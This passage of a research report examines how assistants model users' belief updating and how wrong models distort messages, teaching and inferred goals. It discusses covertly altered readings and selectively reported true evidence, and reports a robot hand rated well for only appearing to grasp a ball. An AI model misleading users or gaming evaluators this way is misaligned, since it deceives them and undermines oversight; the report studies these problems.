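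The slope of 0.949 does not prove that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they respond, because rounding could produce a similar pattern. Suppose someone at 60 makes half of each Bayesian change but reports her belief to the nearest ten. If the Bayesian change is 8, she moves to 64 and reports 60. If it is 12, she moves to 66 and reports 70. Biswas and colleagues therefore present the split as a description of reports, and warn that an unchanged report may hide a small change in belief. Ten reports are also too few to identify a rule reliably. When the researchers simulated people who never updated, their method chose the correct rule 60% of the time, and for some other rules it did so only 4% of the time.

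### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Conservatism may look more widespread than it is because experimenters have mostly tested strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) cites a review of more than 500 experimental treatments with simple two-way evidence, none of which used evidence that pointed to the right answer less than 60% of the time.

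In an online experiment with 500 people, a computer chose one of two decks at random and drew a card from it. Participants knew what each deck contained. After seeing the card, they estimated the probability that the computer had chosen each deck. For example, if diamonds make up 55% of one deck and 45% of the other, drawing a diamond should raise the probability of the first deck from 0.5 to 0.55.

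Participants overreacted to cards that should have left them below 0.6 and underreacted to cards that should have taken them above two-thirds. Augenblick and colleagues define the strength $S$ of a piece of evidence as the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and found that people on average react as if the strength were

$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

The next table converts this formula into beliefs, and shows the α that a linear rule would need in order to match them.

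| Correct belief | Belief under the fitted formula | α needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.519 | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 0.565 | 1.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.641 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.832 | 0.83 |

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how informative a card is, so they pull their estimate of its strength toward a typical value. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, and errors also shrank with practice. Prices in sports betting and stock options followed a similar pattern. They moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was probably weak, and too little when the outcome was close.

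The delegation study does not fit this pattern neatly. One correct answer is weak evidence of an AI's overall accuracy, so under this pattern people would have overreacted to it, but they did not. Repetition may explain the difference, since participants in the card experiment gave less weight to three cards than to a single card that carried the same evidence.

How far people move also depends on what they already believe. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. Those who were nearly certain hardly moved when the AI agreed with them, but when it disagreed they moved a long way, further than people who had been unsure. Under Bayes' rule, the unsure people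 should move further. Evidence three times as likely if the person is over 21 should raise a participant's probability that the person is over 21 from 0.5 to 0.75, but from 0.05 to only 0.14.

Grether's rule has the same problem. Kovach and colleagues tested a rule under which people move part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with the advice, or keep their belief if it already agrees. Across the whole group, this rule predicted new data better than a version of Grether's rule with three adjustable numbers, though it has only one. About half of the participants received details of the AI's accuracy, and the pattern appeared with or without those details. Users of a phone guide are probably like the participants who didn't receive them, since few will know how often its detector is wrong.

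### Messages that should change nothing

Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis should leave a belief unchanged. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people follow this rule, using a story about a series of thefts and two suspects. Some clues named a suspect, while others described details of the investigation that were equally likely whoever was guilty. After a clue of the second kind, many participants reported a belief of exactly 0.5, even if they had strongly suspected one of the two men.

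Albertazzi and colleagues randomly assigned people to three versions of a problem with the same probabilities. The first group read a story that included neutral clues. The second solved the problem with coloured balls from urns, where white balls were the neutral evidence. The third read the story with each neutral clue replaced by a plain statement that there was no new information. The researchers classified 36.7% of the first group as resetting their beliefs after neutral evidence, compared with 21.6% of the second and 8.9% of the third. Since only the presentation differed, it accounts for the difference in results. A user model fitted to someone's behaviour in one format may therefore be wrong in another.

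The card experiment could not have detected these resets. Of the 72 participants who drew a completely uninformative card, 69 answered exactly 50%, but they had also started at 50%. If a blind walker reacts to "wall" as these readers reacted to a neutral clue, the word could undo what she had learned from an earlier landmark.

### Different people, different rules

In *Are People Bayesian?*, El-Gamal and Grether (1995) looked for the set of rules that best explained the choices of 257 students. The experimenters drew six balls with replacement from one of two cages. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The students knew the starting odds of each cage being used, which changed between rounds, and had to say which cage the balls had more likely come from.

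A Bayesian needs at least five Ns to choose cage A if its starting probability is one third, four if it is one half, and three if it is two thirds. Someone who ignores the starting odds always needs four. A strongly conservative student, who gives the starting odds too much weight, needs six, four and two respectively.

With these three rules, El-Gamal and Grether assigned 120 students to Bayes' rule, 93 to ignoring the starting odds and 44 to conservatism. Their statistical penalty for extra rules favoured using only the first two, which put 162 students under Bayes' rule and 95 under ignoring the starting odds. A mildly conservative student can make the same choices as a Bayesian in this task, so the Bayesian counts probably include many students who were only roughly Bayesian.

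Incentives made a difference, with Bayes' rule best describing 64 of the 125 students (51%) who could earn a bonus for a correct answer and 56 of the 132 (42%) who received a flat fee. Grether had earlier confirmed base-rate neglect among people who were inexperienced or had no financial reason to be accurate. In a more recent experiment, participants received two competing models of the same evidence, and *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) classified about 68% of them as Bayesian. The other possible types were people who adopted whichever model fitted best and people who did not change their beliefs at all.

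### What one number per person can capture

Giving each user their own α would distinguish people who react strongly from people who barely react, and it would reproduce the average in the delegation study. It cannot reproduce a reset, because the Bayesian step after a neutral message is zero, and multiplying it by any α still gives zero. It also cannot capture base-rate neglect with one value per user. The user in the first table who halves the exponent on her old belief would need an α of about 1.3 for "fountain" and about −1 for "chair". The comparison by Kovach and colleagues shows that extra parameters help only if the formula has the right shape.

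Bayes' rule is still a reasonable place to start, because no other single rule does clearly better across these tasks. An α of 0.5 would improve predictions in the delegation study but worsen them for weak cards, where people overreact. El-Gamal and Grether conclude that people are not Bayesian, but that Bayes' rule is still the single most likely rule. It predicts the direction in which people will move better than the exact belief they will report. Kovach and colleagues found that 98.1% of updates moved toward the AI's advice or left the belief unchanged, but in the reanalysis of the delegation study, the standard Bayesian rule best described only 6 of 656 series of reports.

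A designer can also keep Bayes' rule and change the probabilities that go into it. Kobayashi notes that many other rules lead to the same beliefs as Bayes' rule applied to a mistaken view of the evidence. Suppose a user follows Bayes' rule but thinks the detector reports a fountain by the lift with probability 0.27, when the true figure is 0.1. On hearing "fountain", her belief goes from 0.2 to 0.44, as the half-strength updater's does, but the two users need different help. Telling her the detector's true reliability would move her to 0.68, while a half-strength updater who already knew it would stay at 0.44.

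## What a wrong update rule does to the information shown

An assistant that matches beliefs chooses each message for its predicted effect on the user's belief. If the assumed update rule is wrong, the message may change that belief too little, too much or not at all. Small errors can matter because people often act only when a belief crosses a threshold.

### A warning that falls short

A user walking to a lift thinks there is a 0.25 probability that it is out of order. The stairs are a nuisance, so she should switch to them only if that probability reaches 0.60. Her phone has detected signs of a fault and estimates the probability at exactly 0.60. It models her as following Bayes' rule (α = 1), so it sends a message that would raise a Bayesian's probability from 0.25 to 0.60.

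In fact she follows the linear rule with α = 0.7. Her new belief is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.495, and she carries on to the lift. To raise her belief to 0.60, the phone needed to show evidence that would take a Bayesian to 0.75, since 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.60. Such evidence has to be nine times as likely if the lift is broken as if it works, but the evidence the phone showed was only four and a half times as likely.

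Even conclusive evidence would raise this user's belief only to 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.775. If her threshold were 0.80, no single message could make her take the stairs.

The opposite mistake leaves a Bayesian user overconfident:

| α the phone assumes | User's real α | Belief the evidence would give a Bayesian | Belief the user reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.495 |
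| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If strong enough evidence exists, the user's belief moves α/α̂ of the way from its old value to the phone's target, where α̂ is the value of α that the phone assumes.

The overconfidence in the last row does no immediate harm, because she would take the stairs at 0.60 anyway. But suppose the phone's own belief were 0.50, which is too low to justify taking the stairs. To bring an α = 0.7 user to 0.50, the phone would send evidence that brings a Bayesian user to 0.607, and a Bayesian user would make a needless detour. If the hazard were an open lift shaft, a needless detour would be by far the less serious mistake, so a designer unsure of α might sensibly assume a low value.

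Repeating the warning might help the user who stopped at 0.495. But the phone's user model already puts her at 0.60 and predicts that another warning would widen the gap, so the phone has no reason to repeat it.

Repetition also takes time. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) illustrates this with a rover that has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. The rover can measure a rock from a distance, though less reliably than up close. The software correctly treats the sensor as accurate, but the human supervisor, who can override any action, thinks it is very poor. One distant measurement is enough for the software to rate a rock as good, but it barely changes the supervisor's belief, and she may still refuse to let the rover pick the rock up. Enough repeated measurements would persuade her, but they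 could take longer than driving to every rock.

Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem. When the state changes at random, old disagreements can fade by themselves, because people's initial beliefs become less relevant. The rocks never change, so only more measurements can reduce disagreement about them. This part of their work is theoretical, because their simulations covered only tasks in which the human and the machine both knew the state.

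### An altered instrument

In the spacecraft game, the assistant altered a reading instead of choosing between messages. Reddy and colleagues let it rotate the craft's tilt indicator, and described each player's misperception with a curve with two adjustable numbers. A simpler model with one number shows how such a correction can go wrong.

Suppose the user perceives $g$ times the tilt shown, so that someone with $g=0.9$ sees a tilt of 10 degrees as 9. The assistant assumes a value $\hat g$ and shows the true tilt divided by $\hat g$. The user then believes

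$$g\times\frac{\text{tilt}}{\hat g}=\frac{g}{\hat g}\times\text{tilt}$$

Without the assistant she would believe $g$ times the tilt. The alteration therefore helps only if

$$\left|\frac{g}{\hat g}-1\right|<\left|g-1\right|$$

For a user with $g=0.9$ and a true tilt of 10 degrees:

| Assumed ĝ | Tilt shown | Tilt the user believes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no alteration) | 10.0° | 9.0° | 1.0° too low |
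| 0.85 | 11.8° | 10.6° | 0.6° too high |
| 0.8 | 12.5° | 11.25° | 1.25° too high |

Both alterations correct in the right direction, but only the smaller one helps. The break-even value of $\hat g$ is $g/(2-g)$, about 0.82 for this user. A larger bias leaves more room for error, so a user with $g=0.6$ benefits from any $\hat g$ between 0.43 and 1. Any alteration harms a user who already sees the tilt correctly.

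Using one setting for everyone can therefore reduce the error for some users while increasing it for others. If half the users have $g=0.8$ and half have $g=1$, a shared $\hat g$ of 0.9 cuts the first group's error from 20% to 11% and raises the second group's from zero to 11%.

Reddy and colleagues avoided this by fitting the distortion to each player. With the altered indicator, players kept the craft closer to level (F(1, 11) = 6.30, p < .05). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that they could tell when it was tilted rose from 5.67 without the assistant to 6.33 with it. Their agreement that they could straighten it in time hardly changed, from 4.42 to 4.58. Everyone played without the assistant first, so practice may have contributed, although performance was fairly flat until the assistance began and then improved sharply.

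### Is an altered reading honest?

An exaggerated indicator shows a false number so that a biased person ends up with a true belief. The best defence is that people care about what is happening to the craft and use the number only to find out. This defence requires $\hat g$ to be close enough to $g$. When $g$ is 0.9 and $\hat g$ is 0.8, the number is false and the person's belief is further from the truth than it would have been without help.

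The user may also be unable to discover the mistake. Reddy and colleagues blended the body of the spacecraft into the background to make the indicator more prominent, which also made it harder for players to check the indicator against the body. A second person looking at the same screen would see a reading adjusted for the first user.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, altered an adviser's stated confidence in a similar way. Participants chose between two answers to a question, such as which city a photograph showed, then saw advice that was right about 80% of the time and could revise their choice. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI. People changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose a new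 confidence scale, which never changed the recommended answer. Overstating the advice's confidence improved people's final answers across four tasks.

However, the improvement is an average, and the new scale misinforms anyone who takes a stated probability literally. One of the two numbers that define the scale sets a minimum confidence. If that number is 1, advice no better than a coin toss is shown with 73% confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered advice can mislead users, and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use.

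An assistant can mislead people by showing them only some of the true evidence. In the lift example, the phone's evidence as a whole justifies a belief of 0.60 that the lift is faulty, but the α = 0.7 user would reach 0.60 only after seeing evidence that justifies 0.75. The phone could supply it by reporting the signs of a fault and leaving out the signs that the lift works. A Bayesian user who saw the same reports would reach a belief of 0.75, which is too high, even though every report was true.

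Telling people about an alteration gives them a chance to correct for it. Reddy and colleagues mention the warning engraved on car mirrors that objects may be closer than they appear. But a pilot who knows that the indicator exaggerates may scale the reading back down and return to her original underestimate. An altered reading may therefore be more effective when it is kept secret, which is a good reason to be wary of using one. A more honest design would be a dial whose needle swings further for each degree but whose printed numbers are correct.

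### Landmarks missing from the map

If an assistant can only choose between accurate reports, a wrong user model is less likely to create a false belief, but it can still waste the user's time. Reddy and colleagues tested this in their 2D navigation study.

Twelve people moved around a five-by-five grid. They could face in four directions, which makes 100 possible states. The screen showed the goal but not the participant's position. At each step, participants read the name of one object directly in front of them, and the screen marked every place where their map showed that object. They could then move forward, turn, or stay and wait for another message.

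There were 78 objects, divided equally into three classes:

- objects that existed in only one place and were missing from the participant's map
- objects that were on the map but existed in several places, such as plants
- objects that existed in only one place and were on the map.

The assistant knew where everything was and could see every object in front of the participant. Its user model had one adjustable number, θ, for how much the user took objects in the first class into account. At θ = 1 the user used them like any others, and at θ = 0 the user ignored them. The true value was 0, as it would be for the newcomer in the corridor who did not know where the fountain was.

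Each participant had three practice runs, then five runs of up to 25 steps in each of three conditions. The first condition had no assistant to choose the object. In the second, an untrained assistant always assumed θ = 1. In the third, a trained assistant estimated θ from the actions people took in the first two conditions. It pooled data from several participants because each person supplied too little data alone.

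Belief matching explains why the untrained assistant kept naming landmarks that were missing from the map. Suppose a user starts with equal belief in all 100 states, and the assistant is certain where she is. An unmapped statue is visible from two states, a mapped fountain from four and plants from ten. With θ = 1, the assistant predicts that "statue" will raise the user's belief in her true state from 0.01 to 0.50, compared with 0.25 for "fountain" and 0.10 for "plant". It says "statue", but her belief stays at 0.01, so even "plant" would have been more informative.

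The mistake then carries over to the next prediction, where the assistant treats a user who is completely lost as if she had narrowed her position down to two states.

The trained assistant learned that θ was 0 and named only landmarks that were both unique and on the map. Participants reached the goal significantly faster with it than without an assistant (F(1, 11) = 18.02, p < .01). Reddy and colleagues also report that people moved toward the goal faster with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, though they give no significance test for that comparison. The questionnaire used a seven-point scale, on which 7 means strong agreement:

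| Statement | No assistant | Untrained (θ = 1) | Trained (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was often able to infer my position and orientation | 5.50 | 5.67 | 6.83 |
| I was often able to move toward the goal | 5.50 | 5.58 | 6.83 |
| I often found the guidance helpful | 6.00 | 5.50 | 6.92 |
| I often forgot where I believed I was | 3.17 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

The trained assistant differed significantly from no assistant on all four ratings (p < .01). The untrained assistant did not differ significantly on any of them (p > .05), and its average helpfulness rating was half a point lower than with no assistant. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. But people rated the untrained assistant about the same as unselected messages, even though it had perfect knowledge of the building and an objective designed to help.

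Participants always used the trained assistant last, because it needed data from the other conditions, so practice could explain some of its advantage. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the improvement was sudden, as in the spacecraft game. A more important limit is that the researchers created the bias themselves and gave the assistant the one adjustable number that could describe it. The study shows what harm a wrong value can do, but not how often a designer would think to include the right number.

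### A wrong prior and a wrong learning rate

In *machine teaching*, a closely related problem, a teacher chooses a short series of examples to lead a learner to the right rule for a task, just as an assistant chooses observations to lead a user to the right belief. Both choices depend on a model of how the other party learns.

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when parts of that model are wrong. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, such as different ways to tell moths from butterflies, and gives each one a starting score, which serves as its prior. Each labelled example multiplies the score of every hypothesis that disagrees with the label by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A learner with $\eta=1$ drops a hypothesis after one mistake, while a learner with a small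 $\eta$ needs many. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its score, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that bring the expected error below a target $\varepsilon$.

Their first theorem concerns a teacher who is wrong about the prior. If the assumed starting score of every hypothesis is between $1-\delta_1$ and $1+\delta_2$ times the true score, then

$$\text{learner's error}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}$$

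If the target is 5% and the starting scores are wrong by up to 20% in either direction, the error is at most 7.5%. The error is limited because each example multiplies the real score and the assumed score by the same number, so a score that starts 20% too high is still 20% too high after a hundred examples.

A limited error can still matter near a threshold. If the user on her way to the lift starts with a belief of 0.15 instead of 0.25, the phone's message raises it only to 0.44, even if she updates exactly by Bayes' rule.

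The second theorem shows that a mistake about the learning rate has no such limit. For any target and any size of mistake, there are problems in which the teacher stops while the learner's error is still at least one half. The proof needs only two hypotheses, one always right and one always wrong. After $k$ examples,

$$\text{real odds on the wrong one}=\text{odds the teacher calculates}\times\left(\frac{1-\eta}{1-\tilde\eta}\right)^{k}$$

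where $\tilde\eta$ is the rate the teacher assumes. If the teacher overestimates the rate, the fraction is above 1 and the discrepancy grows with every example.

Suppose a learner has a rate of 0.5, but the teacher assumes it is 0.75. Each example halves the score of the wrong hypothesis, but the teacher expects it to divide the score by four. The learner starts with odds of 164 to 1 on the wrong hypothesis, and the teacher aims for an error of 1%.

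| Examples shown | Odds the teacher calculates | Real odds | Learner's real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 164 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 10.2 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| 14 | below 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The teacher stops after seven examples, but the learner needs 14 and is still more likely to be wrong than right. If the two rates are swapped, the teacher gives 14 examples to a learner who needed seven, which wastes time but leaves the learner with the right answer.

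In this report's terms, the learning rate is part of the update rule, and the prior is the belief the rule starts from. A low learning rate works like an exponent $c$ below 1 in Grether's formula. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry more about a wrong update rule than about a wrong guess at the user's prior, at least when the assistant sends many messages in a row.

That result describes the worst case, however, and its proof uses a learner whose starting odds make the teacher fail. Devidze and colleagues also simulated a more ordinary problem, with 160 pictures of moths and butterflies and 67 hypotheses. Teaching still worked well when they distorted the prior. A teacher that overestimated the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, while one that underestimated it could need a very large number of examples.

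### Stopping too early

A teacher with the wrong learning rate can choose poor examples or stop at the wrong time. Devidze and colleagues found that stopping at the wrong time caused most of the harm. In the two-hypothesis problem it is the only possible error, because every example is equally useful and the teacher decides only how many to give. The phone that gave only one warning also stopped at the wrong time.

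Software tutors have to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated students who either knew a skill or did not. At each practice question, slow students had a 5% chance of learning the skill and fast students had a 30% chance. A tutor fitted to a mixture of the two groups used a single rate of about 10% for everyone, and ended practice when it calculated a 95% probability that the student had learned the skill. It stopped too early for 5.5% of slow students and 0.3% of fast ones. When the tutor used the correct rate for each group, the figures were 3.0% and 2.0%.

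The gap can be much wider when people differ in which information they can use. In *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation*, Balzan, Santos and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 30 students who had to identify a target from 15 features. There were three types of student, each unable to see five of the features, and about 90% of each group belonged to one type. After announcing a feature, the teacher asked one randomly chosen student whether they could see it. The teacher stopped announcing features when its own calculation pointed to the right answer.

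After 40 earlier targets, the teacher had learned what each group could usually see. The average share of students who identified the target had risen from 81% to 91%, but the number of sessions in which every student did so had fallen from 102 to 40 out of 300. In the majority type, 99% of students identified the target, compared with 14% in the minority types. A designer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the teacher was improving.

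### Checking what the user has learned

Devidze and colleagues suggest that the teacher should measure the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop. In the two-hypothesis problem, a short quiz after seven examples would show that the learner was still wrong about half the time. The teacher could then keep teaching without working out the true learning rate.

*Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) presents a teaching algorithm that tracks the learner's progress without needing to know their update rule, and it gives guarantees for several kinds of learner. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) covers learners, whether people or language models, who make mistakes when they reason from examples. The teacher looks for examples that will probably lead such a learner to a nearly correct answer, but it still needs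 an estimate of how error-prone the learner is.

The best evidence from people comes from *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024). The 206 participants watched a simulated agent move around two simple games, worked out what it was trying to achieve, and then predicted its route in new situations. One group saw demonstrations the software had selected in advance. Another also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer if they made a mistake. A third received further demonstrations and tests aimed at whatever they had misunderstood. The software represented each person's understanding as a large set of possible beliefs and revised it after every test.

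The typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same for all three groups. Lee and colleagues measured the loss for each prediction, meaning how much worse it was than the best route. The average loss was 0.42 with the preset lessons and 0.24 with tests and further teaching, a reduction of 43% (p = .027). Most of the difference came from the harder game. The group that took tests without further teaching had an average loss of 0.29, not significantly different from either of the others. This suggests that measuring progress helps most when the teacher also responds to the results.

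The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the agent, although their predictions differed, so these ratings were a poor substitute for a test. When a phone is used to check what someone knows, "Do you know where you are?" may therefore be a less informative question than "Which way is the café?"

Users can also ask for information. When Balzan and colleagues let students ask about features, every student identified the target in all 300 sessions. A teacher that kept announcing features after it would otherwise have stopped achieved the same result, but took about 2.7 more steps on average. The researchers had made sure that every type of student could identify every target from the features they could see. For the navigators, the equivalent would be a button for saying "I don't know where that is".

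Measuring progress does not help much if the assistant interprets the measurements with the wrong rule. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who improved gradually, taught by a tutor that assumed a student either knows a skill or does not. The tutor received every answer, yet it declared mastery when slow students had a 49% chance of getting a question right and fast students had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group made the results slightly worse, at 45% and 56%. The tutor could fit gradual learning only by assuming that students who know a skill get about four questions in ten wrong, so it accepted mediocre results as mastery. A tutor that used the correct gradual model declared mastery at about 96% for both groups.

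## What a wrong update rule does to the goals an assistant infers

An assistant can do belief matching without knowing what the user wants, but many other kinds of help depend on knowing her goal. A phone can't suggest another place for coffee unless it has inferred that she wanted coffee. It usually infers this by looking for a goal that would make her actions sensible. Whether they are sensible depends on what she believes, so an error in the user model can lead to an error about her goals.

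### A walk to a closed café

A user comes to a fork in a corridor. The café is on the left, with a courtyard beyond it, and a coffee machine is on the right. The café has closed early. Her phone assigns a probability of 0.7 to her wanting coffee and 0.3 to her wanting the courtyard.

A user who wants to go to the courtyard turns left with probability 0.9, as does one who wants coffee if the café is open. If the café is closed, a user who wants coffee turns left with probability 0.1. The phone averages the two probabilities for coffee, weighted by how likely the user thinks it is that the café is open. She was 90% sure it was open before the phone told her that the café's lights were off, which is 36 times as likely if the café is closed. She then turned left.

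| What the phone assumes about her | Her belief that the café is open | Chance she turns left if she wants coffee | Probability that she wants coffee, given that she turned left |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows it is closed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| She follows Bayes' rule | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| She makes half the Bayesian change | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| She ignored the message | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

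Suppose she wants coffee and ignored the message. Under the correct user model, her turn is almost no evidence about her goal, and the phone should tell her that the café is closed and the machine is behind her. If the phone assumes her beliefs are accurate, it infers from a single turn that she probably wants the courtyard, and guides her there.

More data of the same kind makes this error worse. If the café closes early on three different days and she turns left each time, the phone that assumes her beliefs are accurate puts the probability that she wants coffee at 0.003, while the correct model still puts it at 0.64.

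The case follows the closed noodle shop of Evans and colleagues, whose program avoids the mistake by considering many possible people at once. Each has their own preferences, their own starting belief about which shops are open and their own level of random error. The program assumes that a person takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathrm{EU}(a)}$$

where $\mathrm{EU}(a)$ is how good the action looks given what that person believes. At $\beta=0$ they act at random, and as $\beta$ grows they nearly always take the action that looks best. Researchers call someone who behaves like this *noisily rational*. The program then applies Bayes' rule to the whole collection of possible people.

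Evans and colleagues also showed 40 people the route past the closed shop and asked them to explain it. One wrote that the man was "heading towards the noodle shop first" and settled for the vegetarian café when he found the shop closed. People cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than an effort to avoid temptation, and their top three explanations were also the program's three most probable. This shows that the inference comes naturally to people, but not that it is correct, because the man in the picture had no real preferences to check it against. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

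### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner covers everything involved in that step, including beliefs, the update rule, biases and slips. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$, and must infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

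Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. With no limits on the planner, the user at the fork could want coffee, hate coffee or want nothing. Watching her in more places doesn't help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

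An assistant that prefers the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can still infer absurd goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. One of the simplest explanations they find is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does at each moment, which makes her perfectly rational. Both are short because they add little to a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to reproduce. A realistic account needs more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine.

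An assistant that prefers the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible account of the café user gives an account in which she wants to avoid coffee and always picks the action that serves that goal worst. The second account predicts the same behaviour and takes hardly any longer to describe.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that the realistic account is much longer than the absurd ones. They support this conjecture with evidence about how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account is a single character.

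An assistant with one wrong rule reaches a confident wrong answer about the goal. The theorem shows that an assistant that allowed every possible planner would reach no answer, though no designer would go that far. To infer goals usefully, an assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people tend to want or how rational they are that cannot be learned from any amount of behaviour. A modest example is that people usually notice a locked door in front of them.

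### Telling a false belief from a different goal

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has strong cards, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want to win his money and judge from her cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. Both explanations lead to the same action, although they involve opposite goals and opposite beliefs.

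If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. Because she is a person, we can instead watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Either method needs an assumption, such as that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance.

The café user provides the second kind of evidence when she reaches the locked door, because she then knows that the café is closed. Suppose she turns back, and that the probability of doing so is 0.9 for someone who wanted coffee and 0.1 for someone heading for the courtyard. The phone that assumed her beliefs were accurate raises the probability that she wanted coffee from 0.21 to 0.70, while the phone with the correct model raises it from 0.68 to 0.95. The wrong model partly recovers, but only after she has made a wasted walk, and it has to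 treat her first turn as a slip. The phone could have learned her goal sooner by asking her at the fork whether she wanted coffee.

The choices people make when they are unsure of the facts are another source of evidence. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person must trade one kind of mistake against another. It proves that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that uncertainty can make preferences exactly identifiable even if the person decides suboptimally.

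The user on her way to the lift shows why. If she always knew whether it was working, she would take it when it worked and the stairs when it didn't, however much she disliked stairs. When she is unsure, the probability at which she switches to the stairs measures that dislike. She switches once she thinks the lift is broken with probability 0.60, so a needless climb must be 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, times as bad for her as a wasted walk to a broken lift.

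The phone, however, has access to the evidence she has received but not to her beliefs. With an update strength of 0.7 and a starting belief of 0.25, she switches only when the evidence would raise a Bayesian's belief to 0.75. If the phone assumes α = 1, it therefore sets her threshold at 0.75 and infers that a needless climb is three times as bad for her as a wasted walk. It attributes her slow updating to a strong dislike of stairs, and will send her to lifts that may not be working when she would rather avoid them.

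More observations from the same starting belief cannot correct this, because both explanations predict the same switching point. Observations from a different starting belief can distinguish them. If she begins at 0.50, a slow updater switches when the evidence would take a Bayesian to 0.64, while someone who updates fully and hates stairs still switches at 0.75. This test also relies on assumptions that her behaviour alone could not justify, namely that she follows the linear rule and that her dislike of stairs stays the same.

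### When the person is judging the AI

People's ratings of an AI system's behaviour can also mislead it about their goals. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and gave a good rating. Taken at face value, that rating rewards the hand for hovering in front of the ball. If the system knows what the evaluators believed, it can attribute the rating to grasping instead.

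In their formal model, a person cares about a set of features $\omega$, each worth $R(\omega)$, and scores an observation $o$ by

$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the person believes that the feature is present. The system knows the scores and the beliefs, and has to solve for $R$.

Suppose an evaluator cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it scratches the ball. She gives a 5 to every apparent grasp, but no video shows a scratch. Grasping must be worth 5 to her, but her scores give no information about how she values scratches, so a robot trained on them might scratch every ball. If another video convinces her that the hand has both grasped and scratched the ball, and she gives that video a 2, then a scratch must be worth −3.

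Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity disappears if the beliefs that the observations produce can be combined, by adding and scaling, to make every combination of features that can occur. The beliefs don't have to be true, but they have to be varied enough and the system has to know what they are. Any error about them carries over into the inferred values. If the evaluator thought the scratch was only half as deep as the system assumes, the scratch's real value to her is −6, and the system will underestimate how much she minds.

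No one can specify a person's beliefs that precisely, so Lang and Forré also look for a looser requirement. A belief model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true one allows. Such a model can replace the true one, provided that its own ambiguity also disappears. It is hard to meet both conditions, because a more flexible model covers more but usually leaves more undetermined. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models out of large AI models, but they have not tested this in an experiment.

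### How far a small error can spread

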